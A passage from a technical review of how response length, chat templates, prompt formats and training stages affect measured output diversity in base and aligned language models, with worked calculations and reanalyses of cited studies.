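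A more basic limitation of Diversity Decile for comparing response sets is that its underlying scores measure variety within a single text. A model that wrote the same varied story sixteen times would get sixteen high deciles. A version for response sets would need a reference collection of whole sets at each length. The collection would also have to suit the task, since thresholds based on short stories by two models are of little use for judging advice or summaries.

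The table gives the usual effect of longer responses on measured diversity, with the number of responses fixed.

| Metric | Effect of longer responses on measured diversity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Lower, especially for single words | Derivation, subtitles |
| EAD for single words | Lower for 16 responses; level or higher for thousands | Calculation, subtitles |
| Compression ratio | Lower diversity, as the ratio rises | News articles |
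| Self-repetition | Lower diversity, as the score rises | News articles |
| Self-BLEU between pairs | Little change | News articles and summaries |
| Jaccard distance | Slightly lower | Calculation |
| Entropy under a language model | Lower | Short stories |
| Average cosine distance | Usually lower; nearly flat or higher with some embedding models | Truncated comments and answers |
| Vendi Score from embeddings | Usually the same direction as cosine distance | Toy model |
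| DSI | Higher | Short stories |

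## How prompt and output format change the scores

Base and aligned models usually receive different inputs, which makes a comparison unfair even if their responses are matched on length. Developers train an aligned model on conversations in a fixed layout, the *chat template*, which puts role markers and special tokens around the user's text and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Software normally applies the same template when someone uses the model. A base model has had no such training, so researchers give it a bare question, a few worked examples (a *few-shot prompt*), or the first words of an answer to continue (*prefilling*).

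Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 the raw prompt and gave the three later training stages the same prompt in their chat template. On AlpacaFarm prompts, about three quarters of the total drop in their diversity score occurred between the base model and the SFT model. The input format also changed only at this step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of the template.

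### A base model and a bare question

A prompt that contains only a question doesn't specify what kind of document the model should continue. On the web, a question may appear at the top of an article, in a list of questions or inside a data file. Lake and colleagues print five responses from a base model to one question, and one is a block of JSON, a structured data format. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) asked base models to complete stories and often got repetitive text or something other than a story.

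They addressed this by prefilling every model's response with the first 20 tokens of a story that someone had posted on Reddit before language models were common. Each writing prompt came with 50 different openings, one per sample, which slightly raises every model's diversity score. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, used "Once upon a time" as the opening for every story. They prefilled base models with the phrase and told aligned models to write a story that began with it. This keeps the base model to one genre, but the aligned model still gets an instruction that the base model does not.

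### Where the response ends

A base model may keep generating text after it has answered the question, because the end marker in pretraining normally comes at the end of a document, and a two-sentence answer is rarely a whole document. The model may add another question, a second answer or the footer of a web page, so the researcher has to decide how much of the text counts as the response.

Khoriaty and colleagues limited responses to 100 new tokens and Springer and colleagues to 512, but either limit can let in text that follows the answer. A *stopping rule* instead ends the response at a particular string. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) used one for a coding benchmark in *The Price of Format*, cutting the output where the model began a new function or class.

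The toy model of pooling from the discussion of length shows what can happen without such a rule. Suppose each response consists of an answer and an equally long continuation, and its embedding is the average of the two parts' embeddings. Suppose also that answers to the same question have a cosine similarity of 0.70, and that any answer has a similarity of 0.10 to any continuation (both values are invented).

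| Text in the score | Average similarity | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Answers, each with a different unrelated continuation (similarity 0.10) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Answers, all with the same continuation | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The answers are the same in every row. Continuations that diverge from one another nearly double the diversity score, and a repeated continuation halves it. Lexical scores can also rise or fall, since the extra text adds new words but lengthens the response.

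Stopping rules can damage an aligned model's responses too. A rule that stops at the first blank line would remove most of a base model's run-on text, but it would also cut many list answers down to their introductory sentence. The introductions to sixteen lists of sleep tips will look very similar, even if the tips differ.

Clean-up can also remove text that the prompt required. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested a training method in which different instructions produce different kinds of answer. In one control, each instruction only told the model to start its answer with a certain word, such as "APPLE" or "BANANA". The paper stripped these words before computing diversity and quality so that they would not count as variety.

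### The same aligned model with and without its template

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of the template by changing only the prompt format. They tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, with a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.9. In three tasks, the models answered everyday questions or wrote sentences containing given words, and in another three they wrote stories. For these six tasks, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts and computed the average cosine distance among the responses to each prompt. In the other three tasks, the models produced a news item, a travel recommendation or a book recommendation. Each model gave 1,024 responses, GPT-4o reduced each response to one label, such as a topic or title, and the score was the entropy of the labels.

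The table shows one task of each kind. The first number in each cell is the score with the full chat template, and the second is the score with the bare instruction.

| Model | Everyday questions (ELI5) | Stories (ROCStory) | Book recommendations (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.14 → 0.21 | 0.19 → 0.38 | 1.49 → 4.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.39 → 0.56 | 4.45 → 4.83 |
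| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.37 | 4.30 → 4.09 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 2.29 → 3.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.26 → 0.37 | 2.61 → 4.34 |

If the entropies use natural logarithms, Llama's effective number of recommended books rose from about 4 to about 56. But on stories, Tulu with its template scored slightly higher than Llama without one, so differences between models can be as large as the effect of the format.

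The bare instruction scored higher than the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The exceptions are Llama on sentences with given words (0.288 with the template, 0.269 without), Tulu on travel, and Qwen on news and books. The news scores are hard to interpret. They lie between 0.05 and 0.22, which as entropies would mean that nearly all of a model's articles shared one topic. Yet in the paper's opening example, the bare instruction produced a broad mix of sport, health and politics, while the template produced mostly science. The travel and book scores exceed 1, which should be impossible because the paper's formula divides the entropy by its maximum. Comparing the two formats within one task is therefore safer than comparing scores between tasks.

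For news items, the lexical scores matched the main result. All five models had higher distinct-2 through distinct-5 scores and lower self-BLEU with the bare instruction. For example, Llama's distinct-2 rose from 0.16 to 0.21.

To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues added two formats between these extremes and tested all four with three models on three tasks. A *fake template* keeps the layout but replaces the special tokens with meaningless ones. A *minimal dialogue* has no special tokens, just the words "user" and "assistant". The fake template brought little improvement. The minimal dialogue did better but stayed well below the bare instruction, so an ordinary word such as "assistant" seems enough to bring back much of the trained behaviour. Qwen's full and fake templates, unlike its other two formats, also contained a system message describing the model as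 a helpful assistant, which may explain part of the difference between its scores.

Raising the temperature increased diversity with both formats, but less with the template. Asking for creativity within the template helped on only some tasks. With a smaller Llama model, it raised the story score only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction. It raised the entropy of travel recommendations above the level for the bare instruction, but cut the entropy of book recommendations from 2.15 to 0.95.

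### Whether bare prompts also changed length or quality

Yun and colleagues report that the number of tokens and sentences in news items varied more with the bare instruction, but they don't report average lengths. If the bare instruction also produced shorter articles, that alone would raise distinct-2. The effect of shorter articles on cosine distance is less clear. Yun and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model in which Foland found no strong length signal, and a doubling of the distance would be a very large length effect even for a more sensitive model.

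Their entropy measurements avoid part of this problem by covering only the first 50 tokens of each response, which depend little on its total length. For 128 instructions, they recorded how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens at each of those 50 steps. Entropy was lower with the template. But without a template, the model may spread probability over different kinds of text as well as different answers, and entropy counts both.

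Responses that don't do the task are a more serious concern. Suppose that with the bare instruction, a share $u$ of Llama's responses had nothing to do with the story, with a cosine distance of 0.9 from everything else, and that the rest were exactly as uniform as with the template. The average distance would be

$$0.19\,(1-u)^2 + 0.9\left(1-(1-u)^2\right)$$

This reaches 0.38 when $u$ is about 0.15, so one irrelevant response in seven would double the score without making the actual stories more varied. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the main experiment has no quality check that would rule it out.

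The paper tested quality separately, with a Llama-3.2-3B model that the researchers fine-tuned on the SFT data for Tülu 3. The model wrote up to 32 responses to each of 805 questions, and a reward model picked the best. Responses with the template won more often than responses without it, however many the model wrote. The researchers also trained another version on the same data without any template, so that the bare instruction was its normal format. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

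| Format in training | Format in use | ROCStory | WritingPrompts | Factual questions (NQ) | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.499 | 39% | 31% |
| Template | Bare | 0.474 | 0.551 | 0.667 | 24% | 16% |
| Bare | Bare | 0.398 | 0.526 | 0.716 | 44% | 31% |

The second row shows high diversity but a large drop in accuracy, as one would expect if removing the template makes the model behave partly like a base model. The last row is a better test of the template because the model keeps its accuracy. Its diversity was still higher than the fully templated model's on eight of the nine tasks. On ROCStory, however, less than a third of the gain remained, so much of the apparent benefit of a bare instruction on that task may have come from the mismatch with training. These results come from single training runs of a small model, and higher diversity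 is not clearly desirable on factual questions, since many of them have one right answer.

A template lowers scores on some tasks. The model in the second row solved 16 per cent of the problems on the coding benchmark with the template and 30 per cent without it. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) gave six models 200 mathematics questions with one worked example, and the chat template lowered accuracy for all six. The template may matter less in such cases because a worked example or the first lines of a program already show the expected answer format.

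*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gives evidence that templates reduce diversity, using the prompt made famous by *Artificial Hivemind*. Fourteen models wrote a metaphor about time with and without their templates. With templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow, and the embeddings of their answers were much more spread out on a two-dimensional plot. Irrelevant text would also spread out the points, but the new metaphors do at least answer the question.

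### Separating the template from the training

None of this compares a base model with its aligned version. Peeperkorn and colleagues did so with three conditions: the base model with a completion prompt, the aligned model with the same completion prompt, and the aligned model with its chat template. If $D$ is the diversity score, the usual gap then splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{base, completion}} - D_{\text{aligned, chat}} = \left(D_{\text{base, completion}} - D_{\text{aligned, completion}}\right) + \left(D_{\text{aligned, completion}} - D_{\text{aligned, chat}}\right)$$

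The first bracket compares different models on the same input, and the second compares one model on different inputs.

The experiment used five pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 53 story prompts, with 50 stories per prompt and a limit of 500 tokens. The aligned models scored lower than their base versions on all three per-prompt metrics (a lexical Vendi Score and two embedding metrics), and the chat template typically reduced diversity further. So the template can exaggerate the difference between base and aligned models, but it did not create the difference in these experiments. This evidence is more convincing than a comparison with bare prompts because the shared story openings give base models much less opportunity to write something other than a story.

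Researchers disagree about which input is fairest. *LLM DNA* (2025), which identifies related models from their responses, recommends leaving out the chat template when a comparison includes base models. Doing so improved its accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent, although results varied by about 5 percentage points between runs, and identifying related models is a different task from measuring diversity. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compared four sizes of one model family and kept each model's own template. The templates differ, and with reasoning switched off, the two larger models get an extra, empty reasoning block in the prompt. The paper kept them because an unfamiliar template could affect behaviour more than the differences between the templates do. The same objection applies to giving a base model a chat template it was not trained on. However, when each model keeps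 its own template, a trend across model sizes could partly reflect the change in template.

### Showing a base model the answer format

Another solution is to show the base model the format in the prompt. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that places a general description of a helpful assistant and three example questions with answers before the user's question. The description and examples stay the same for every user question, and the example answers follow the style of an aligned model. The base model continues the pattern by answering the user's question, and its parameters don't change. Because the layout repeats, the software can end the response when the model starts to write another question.

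The prompt can greatly change a base model's output. On short questions about controversial topics, Lake and colleagues found that responses from the base version of Llama 2 7B averaged 37 words with the question alone and 203 words with URIAL, compared with 412 for the aligned version. Quality can also rise a great deal. *RIDE* (2025) presents a later method that chooses examples more systematically, and reports that with this method the base version of Mistral 7B outperformed the aligned version on all three datasets tested.

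However, the examples can also narrow the responses. If all three example answers open with a friendly sentence, continue with a numbered list and close with a caution, the base model will tend to do the same for every question and every sample. Lake and colleagues' URIAL responses shared more words with one another than the bare-question responses did. But they were also over five times as long on the controversial questions and contained less irrelevant text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the influence of the examples. In another variant, Lake and colleagues replaced the human-written example answers with answers from the aligned model. This helps test whether a base model can imitate its aligned version, but it makes the prompt even less neutral for measuring what the base model would do by itself.

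If a researcher uses different few-shot examples for each sample, some of the variety in the responses comes from the prompt. Peeperkorn and colleagues avoided few-shot prompts for this reason.

### Stock openings, headings and lists

Output format can affect the scores even when both models receive suitable prompts. Suppose a model writes sixteen 60-word responses that all begin with the same ten-word sentence and otherwise never repeat a word pair. Distinct-2 is then 0.86 instead of 1, but it is 0.97 if the responses are 300 words long. A stock opening therefore lowers Distinct-2 most when responses are short or truncated. It should also make the responses' embeddings more similar, by an amount that depends on its share of the text.

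*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measured how common such openings are in introductions that models wrote for different personas. It took 500 texts per model, replaced names and numbers in the first sentence with placeholders, and looked for the most common pattern. For Qwen3-4B, 57 per cent of the first sentences were unique, and 13.6 per cent of the texts shared the most common pattern. For CoSER-Llama-8B, more of the first sentences were unique (74 per cent), but more of the texts also shared the most common pattern (20.5 per cent). Counting exact repeats can therefore miss a template in which the name changes.

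Removing stock openings before scoring isn't always right, because an opening can be part of the content. For example, a story that begins in the middle of an argument differs noticeably from one that begins with the weather. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* classifies creative writing by type of opening, among other features, and finds that the variety of openings collapses even with training methods designed to preserve diversity.

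Headings and bullet points probably affect the scores too, but how much depends on the software. They lower distinct-1 if the tokeniser counts asterisks, hyphens and list numbers as tokens, because these recur in every response, but not if it strips punctuation. An embedding model may place two numbered lists closer together than a list and a paragraph that give the same advice. A controlled test would rewrite each list as prose with the same content and score both versions. The persona study couldn't test this because its models wrote almost no headings.

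### Refusals, reasoning and several answers at once

An aligned model that refuses a request in the same words sixteen times gets a diversity score near the minimum, while a base model that gives varied answers scores higher, even if most of them are useless. But refusing only some of the time raises the score. Suppose, for illustration, that the average distance is 0.30 between two answers, 0.05 between two refusals, and 0.60 between an answer and a refusal. Sixteen answers then score 0.30, sixteen refusals score 0.05, and eight of each score 0.40. The mixed set scores highest, despite having half as many answers as the first, because the average includes the large distances between answers and refusals. Researchers can check for this effect by reporting the refusal rate for each prompt.

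Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, so researchers must also choose whether to score those steps. The steps can be many times longer than the answer, and their wording can differ between samples that reach the same conclusion. A score over the whole output would then mostly measure the diversity of the reasoning. Yun and colleagues switched reasoning off when they compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, and found that the template reduced diversity at every size. Switching reasoning off may not restore variety in the answers, as Karouzos and colleagues found with Olmo 3.

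Some responses list several options, as in "Here are three options" or the sets of metaphors in the audit of *Artificial Hivemind*. An embedding combines the options into one vector, so two lists that share most of their items look similar even if each contains a different unusual idea. Splitting the lists into separate answers avoids this but increases the number of samples, which changes distinct-n, the Vendi Score and any count of groups. The options in one list are also not independent, because the earlier ones are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them.

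Springer and colleagues used that dependence deliberately by asking aligned models for 2, 8 or 32 stories in one response, with an instruction to make them different. They pooled all the stories, and another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other features with one word each. The score was the average entropy of the labels. Asking for several stories at once raised the aligned models' scores, but not to the level of the base models. Since single-word labels are unaffected by headings, list numbers and most differences in phrasing, output format is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, although the base models still had a different prompt.

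## Comparing checkpoints along the training pipeline

Checkpoints from one training run share an architecture, a size and a pretraining corpus, so none of these can explain a difference in their diversity scores. Researchers can also sample from successive checkpoints to find the training stage at which diversity fell. But response length, prompt format and answer quality often change between checkpoints too, and this comparison does not control for them.

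### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They measured the diversity of both models' responses with EAD, cosine distance between sentence embeddings, and an NLI metric. The RLHF model had much lower per-input diversity than the SFT model on the first two metrics and about the same on the third. Across-input diversity fell only slightly on the first two metrics. OPT models of several sizes followed the same pattern.

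The comparison is fairly well controlled. Both models started from the same weights, were trained on the same task and ran at the same temperature, and both should have been able to identify the task from the prompt. Summaries are short, which limits differences in length, but length was not equalised, and EAD corrects for it only weakly with sixteen responses. GPT-4 also rated the RLHF summaries higher, so RLHF may have reduced diversity partly by removing poor summaries.

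The main experiment measured the effect of RLHF on a model already trained with SFT, and did not sample from the base model. Later papers nevertheless cite it for a difference between base and aligned models. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that aligned models are more uniform than their base counterparts in summarisation.

It also covers one kind of task. When Kirk and colleagues tried the metrics on models trained to follow general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that the metrics work poorly on long answers, and they warned that RLHF models write longer ones.

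Best-of-16 sampling generates sixteen summaries of each input with the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Across inputs, the chosen summaries were at least as diverse as ordinary SFT summaries on EAD and cosine distance. Selecting for high reward therefore doesn't by itself explain the loss of diversity across inputs, which depends on how RLHF trains the model to produce high-scoring summaries.

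Increasing the penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the SFT model lowered both performance and per-input diversity. According to the formula for the ideal solution, a larger $\beta$ should instead keep the model closer to the SFT model and preserve more diversity, so the formula is a poor guide to the diversity that real training produces.

### Which stage removes the most diversity

Researchers have attributed the loss of diversity to different training stages. Karouzos and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward-based stage, while Peeperkorn and colleagues found that diversity in story writing fell most steeply at DPO. For reasoning tasks, they cite Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), who attributed the loss to SFT. These findings need not contradict one another, because the studies used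 different models, tasks and training data.

To compare the stages on equal terms, Karouzos and colleagues sampled from the Olmo 3 7B base model and 12 checkpoints trained from it. Three belong to the *Think* line, which learns to reason step by step before answering, and three to the *Instruct* line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The other six are *RL-Zero* models, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

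The 15 tasks cover summarisation, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and questions about values. For each prompt, each model generated 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The researchers removed the reasoning and scored the final answers using EAD, cosine distance, NLI diversity and the Vendi Score.

The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, although the lines are presented as parallel. The table shows this order of training and gives each checkpoint's cosine distance as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the tasks.

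| Training completed | Think line | Instruct line |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only (base) | 100 | 100 |
| SFT on reasoning examples | 38 | 38 (same checkpoint) |
| SFT on direct answers | – | 62 |
| DPO | 34 | 39 |
| RLVR | 38 | 34 |

SFT therefore removes 62 per cent of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38 per cent in the Instruct line. The Instruct figure is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first removed 62 percentage points and the second restored 24, so the claim that SFT reduces diversity doesn't hold for the second round.

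DPO removed 23 points of diversity from the Instruct line (37 per cent of what it had left) and 4 from the Think line (11 per cent). The Think line had less diversity to lose, but that explains only part of the difference.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data. The Think line's SFT examples came from two AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct line's came from a broader set of sources. Imitating only two teacher models could well narrow a model's answers. But the two SFT rounds also differed in their starting checkpoint and in whether the examples contained reasoning. Nobody trained models that differed only in their number of teachers, so the claim that data composition determines the loss of diversity is plausible but untested.

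Some tasks also depart from the averages. The paper says that the Think line lost more diversity than the Instruct line at SFT on all 15 tasks, but its breakdown by task shows the Instruct line losing more on IFEval (51 per cent compared with 45) and on WildBench, a set of real user requests (61 compared with 52). On GSM8K, DPO raised the Instruct line's diversity by 21 points, and RLVR then lowered it by 37.

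Memorised test material probably does not explain the main drop in diversity. Six of the tasks share noticeable amounts of text with the post-training data, so a model might repeat a memorised answer on them. However, the Think line's average loss of diversity at SFT was smaller on those six tasks than on the nine with little overlap (about 57 per cent versus 66 per cent).

The RL-Zero models retained 93 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, but most of them also remained close to the base model in quality. On GSM8K, their first answers were correct 50 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the final Think model. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. Because a model that training has barely changed will keep most of its diversity, these results do not show that reinforcement learning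 without prior SFT and DPO is harmless to diversity.

One RL-Zero model did improve a great deal after longer training on code, solving 66.5 per cent of HumanEval problems on a single attempt, compared with 1.6 per cent for the base model. Its cosine distance was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41, but only 0.07 among correct answers. The high overall distance came mainly from differences involving wrong answers.

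### Length and format in the Olmo 3 comparison

Karouzos and colleagues used the same temperature and top-p for all the models but did not match response lengths. They argue that length doesn't explain their results because tasks with similar response lengths can differ greatly in diversity. Answers averaged 137 words on GSM8K and 142 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the average cosine distance was 0.13 on GSM8K and 0.26 on TruthfulQA.

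Those figures are averages over all 13 models, so they can't show whether the base model wrote longer or shorter answers than the aligned models on the same task. Any difference in length may matter little, though, because the embedding model is a version of mpnet, which was hardly affected by length in Liu and Shu's truncation test.

To test the effect of format, the study mainly examines the reasoning that Think models write before they answer. Unlike Peeperkorn and colleagues, it does not separate the effect of the chat template from that of training, so some of the drop between the base model and the first SFT checkpoint may come from the template.

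### Why EAD rises while cosine distance falls

On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while cosine distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models express the same content in more varied words. But the base model's EAD is so low that a different explanation seems more likely.

Their EAD averages five ratios. In ordinary prose, the three ratios for sequences of three to five tokens should be close to 1, so the average should be at least about 0.6. A score of 0.80 is normal for prose, but a score of 0.23 is possible only if most of the longer sequences are repeats.

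The repetition is more likely to be within individual stories than between them. If the sixteen stories shared most of their text, their embeddings would be close together, but the base model's cosine distance is higher on stories than on any other task. Language models often get stuck in a loop and repeat themselves within a single response.

Suppose each of sixteen stories is a different passage repeated five times. About four fifths of the longer sequences are then repeats, so EAD is near 0.2. Repeating a passage changes its embedding only a little, so the cosine distance is about the same as if each passage appeared once. This would produce the observed combination even if the aligned model's vocabulary were not rich.

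Other results fit this explanation. The base model has its lowest EAD on the four tasks with the longest average outputs, and longer outputs give a model more chances to loop. On most of the mathematics and code tasks, EAD falls from the base model to the final Think model. The paper doesn't report how often the base model loops, so the explanation remains an inference.

The rise in EAD is therefore weak evidence of more varied wording. The drop in cosine distance is also harder to interpret, because finished stories are being compared with base-model text that may be repetitive or stray from the prompt. A judge model preferred the final model of each line to the base model in more than 97 per cent of story comparisons. Lake and colleagues studied what such losses of diversity consist of, which is directly relevant to this problem.

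The sampling settings may have contributed to the repetition, since a lower temperature can make loops more common. The base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, but the main experiment used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model. At the recommended settings, the base model's EAD on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, still far below that of ordinary prose.

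The base model's cosine distance also changed with the settings. Averaged over the tasks, it was 0.323 in the main experiment and 0.368 at the recommended settings. The final Think model's average distance is 36 per cent of the first value and 32 per cent of the second, so the choice of 0.6 slightly understates the average gap between the two models.

Results on individual tasks changed more. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the base model's distance was 0.29 in the main experiment and 0.43 at the recommended settings. On CNN/DailyMail, the distance was slightly higher in the main experiment. These comparisons don't isolate temperature, because top-p also changed, and the recommended value excludes more tokens.

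### Switching off the reasoning

To test whether written reasoning makes final answers less diverse, Karouzos and colleagues placed an empty reasoning block at the start of each Think model's response, so that the model answered immediately. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task and conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights.

Their scores support that conclusion on most tasks. On the 12 tasks other than summarisation, the final Think model's cosine distance changed by less than 0.001 on average, although it rose or fell by up to 0.06 on individual tasks. The summarisation results are very different. The quality columns below give the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

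| Task | Distance: base | Distance: Think | Distance: Think without reasoning | Quality: Think | Quality: Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

On Reddit posts, removing the reasoning doubled the distance and closed 84 per cent of the gap with the base model. It closed 69 per cent of the gap on CNN/DailyMail and 21 per cent on XSum. The paper's claim that no task showed recovery is therefore wrong by its own main metric.

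The summaries also became much worse, so the extra distance may come from bad summaries rather than different good ones. An empty reasoning block is unfamiliar input for a model trained to reason, which could cause both changes. Outside summarisation, the test is good evidence that writing out reasoning does not cause the uniformity of the final answers.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

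If a base model gives eight correct answers and eight different wrong ones, training that removes the errors will lower its diversity score, and most users would welcome the loss. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers on six tasks that a program can mark. Let $D_a$ be the average cosine distance among all 16 responses, and $D_c$ the distance among only the correct ones. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

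$$\text{share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{aligned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{aligned}}}$$

The table applies this formula to the paper's scores for the base model and the final Instruct model.

| Task | Base: all | Base: correct | Instruct: all | Instruct: correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
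| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

On every task except HumanEval, most of the loss of diversity remains after wrong answers are removed. The paper's text gives somewhat lower shares: 83 per cent for IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and under 10 per cent for HumanEval. For MBPP the text gives 38 per cent, but the scores in the paper's tables give 62 per cent for the final Instruct model and 65 per cent for the final Think model.

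The HumanEval result deserves little weight. Computing $D_c$ requires at least two correct answers to a problem. According to the paper's main results, the base model solved only 14 per cent of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Its score for correct answers would therefore come from at most 23 problems, while the Instruct model's would come from nearly all 164. The paper also gives the base model's average accuracy as 18 per cent, which is inconsistent with the 14 per cent figure because average accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems solved at least once.

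The same selection affects the other tasks, but less. The base model mainly solves easy problems, which may have fewer distinct solutions. Computing $D_c$ only on problems that both models solved at least twice would compare the models on the same problems.

For code, the researchers also compared the structure of correct programs, using the Jaccard distance between fragments of their syntax trees. On MBPP, the distance was 0.93 for the base model and 0.59 for the final Think model, clear evidence that the Think model's programs were more uniform. On HumanEval, the distances were 0.59 and 0.53. The paper's text compares the Think model's HumanEval score with a score of 0.89 from MBPP, which makes the difference on HumanEval look much larger than it is.

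The Vendi Score also needs correcting for the number of responses, since it usually rises as responses are added. Among correct answers to GSM8K, the base model scored 1.7 and the final Think model 1.3, but the base model had about eight correct answers per problem and the Think model about fifteen. The gap would probably be wider if both had the same number. For example, with the base model's $D_c$ of 0.135, the equal-similarity formula gives 1.8 for eight answers and 2.1 for sixteen.

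Variety among correct answers may have practical value. On algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and one of the RL-Zero models were both right about 49 per cent of the time, but the cosine distance between correct answers was twice as large for the RL-Zero model. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. Because the two started at the same accuracy, this is better evidence than the gains on GSM8K, where the final Think model scored 93 per cent and had little room to improve.

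Even among correct answers, cosine distance doesn't distinguish different methods from different explanations of the same method. The study borrowed its structural metric for code from Shypula and colleagues, who also examine diversity among good answers.

### Stories from base and instruction-tuned models

In their story experiment, Springer and colleagues measured the entropy of content labels such as location and genre, so wording has little effect on the score. They compared base Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with their officially released instruction-tuned versions, using four sizes per family, with sizes across the two families ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

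In both families, the instruction-tuned models had much lower entropy than their base models. Larger base models were more diverse, while larger instruction-tuned models were less diverse when asked for one story at a time, so the gap was widest for the largest models. The gap remained when the researchers told the instruction-tuned models to brainstorm ideas first.

The experiment holds architecture and pretraining constant within each pair, but not the form of the prompt. It also doesn't filter for quality, so any off-topic stories would add unusual labels and raise the entropy.

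Entropy rose with the size of the base model, which makes poor quality less convincing as the whole explanation for base models' high entropy. Larger base models usually write more coherently, so if incoherence were the main source of the entropy, it should have fallen with size.

We can't tell from the released pairs which part of post-training causes the loss of diversity, because developers combine several methods. Springer and colleagues therefore ran their own SFT experiments. Models that fitted the SFT data more closely wrote less diverse stories, and adding SFT examples reduced diversity further. This is more direct evidence that SFT can make content less diverse, because they varied the training.

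They also tested a method that leaves the choice of content to pretraining. Each pretraining document begins with a short annotation of its topic and other features. During SFT, the model learns to write responses that follow such annotations but is not trained on which annotations to produce. In their 2.5-billion-parameter model, the method closed roughly 85 per cent of the gap in story diversity between base and post-trained models. The result supports the idea that ordinary SFT narrows a model's choice of subjects while teaching it to answer.

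### A base model that scores 9.26 out of 10

The causal claim in *The Alignment Tax* relies on the Qwen3-14B test, in which the base model averaged 9.26 groups out of 10 and the aligned model averaged 3.58. The grouping rule and the response length complicate that claim.

The paper defines similarity as the Jaccard overlap of two-character sequences, such as "th" and "he", and groups two responses together if the overlap is at least 0.4. A response joins a group if it is similar enough to any one member, so nine similar pairs out of 45 can put all ten responses into one group. A score near 10 mainly means that the responses share little text, whether they are ten different facts, ten wordings of one fact or ten rambling passages.

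The paper may also describe the rule inaccurately. A stricter threshold can only split groups, so it should lower the share of questions with a single group. But the paper reports that in a larger run this share rises from 28 to 55 per cent as the threshold tightens from 0.3 to 0.5, so the code must do something other than what the paper describes.

The limit of ten groups does not by itself create a false gap. It can only hide variety in the base model, which makes the measured gap too small. The real difficulty is that a score near the ceiling says little about the size of a loss. Suppose a model has $M$ equally likely kinds of answer. Ten draws then contain on average

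$$M\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{M}\right)^{10}\right)$$

different kinds. The table uses this formula to estimate $M$ from the paper's average group counts, including two model families for which it tested the SFT checkpoint. The estimates assume equal probabilities, so they only illustrate how the scale behaves.

| Model family | Base | After SFT | Final model | Estimated $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
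| Mistral 7B / Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | 60 → 30 → 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 | 80 → 43 → 62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.26 | – | 3.58 | 58 → 4 |

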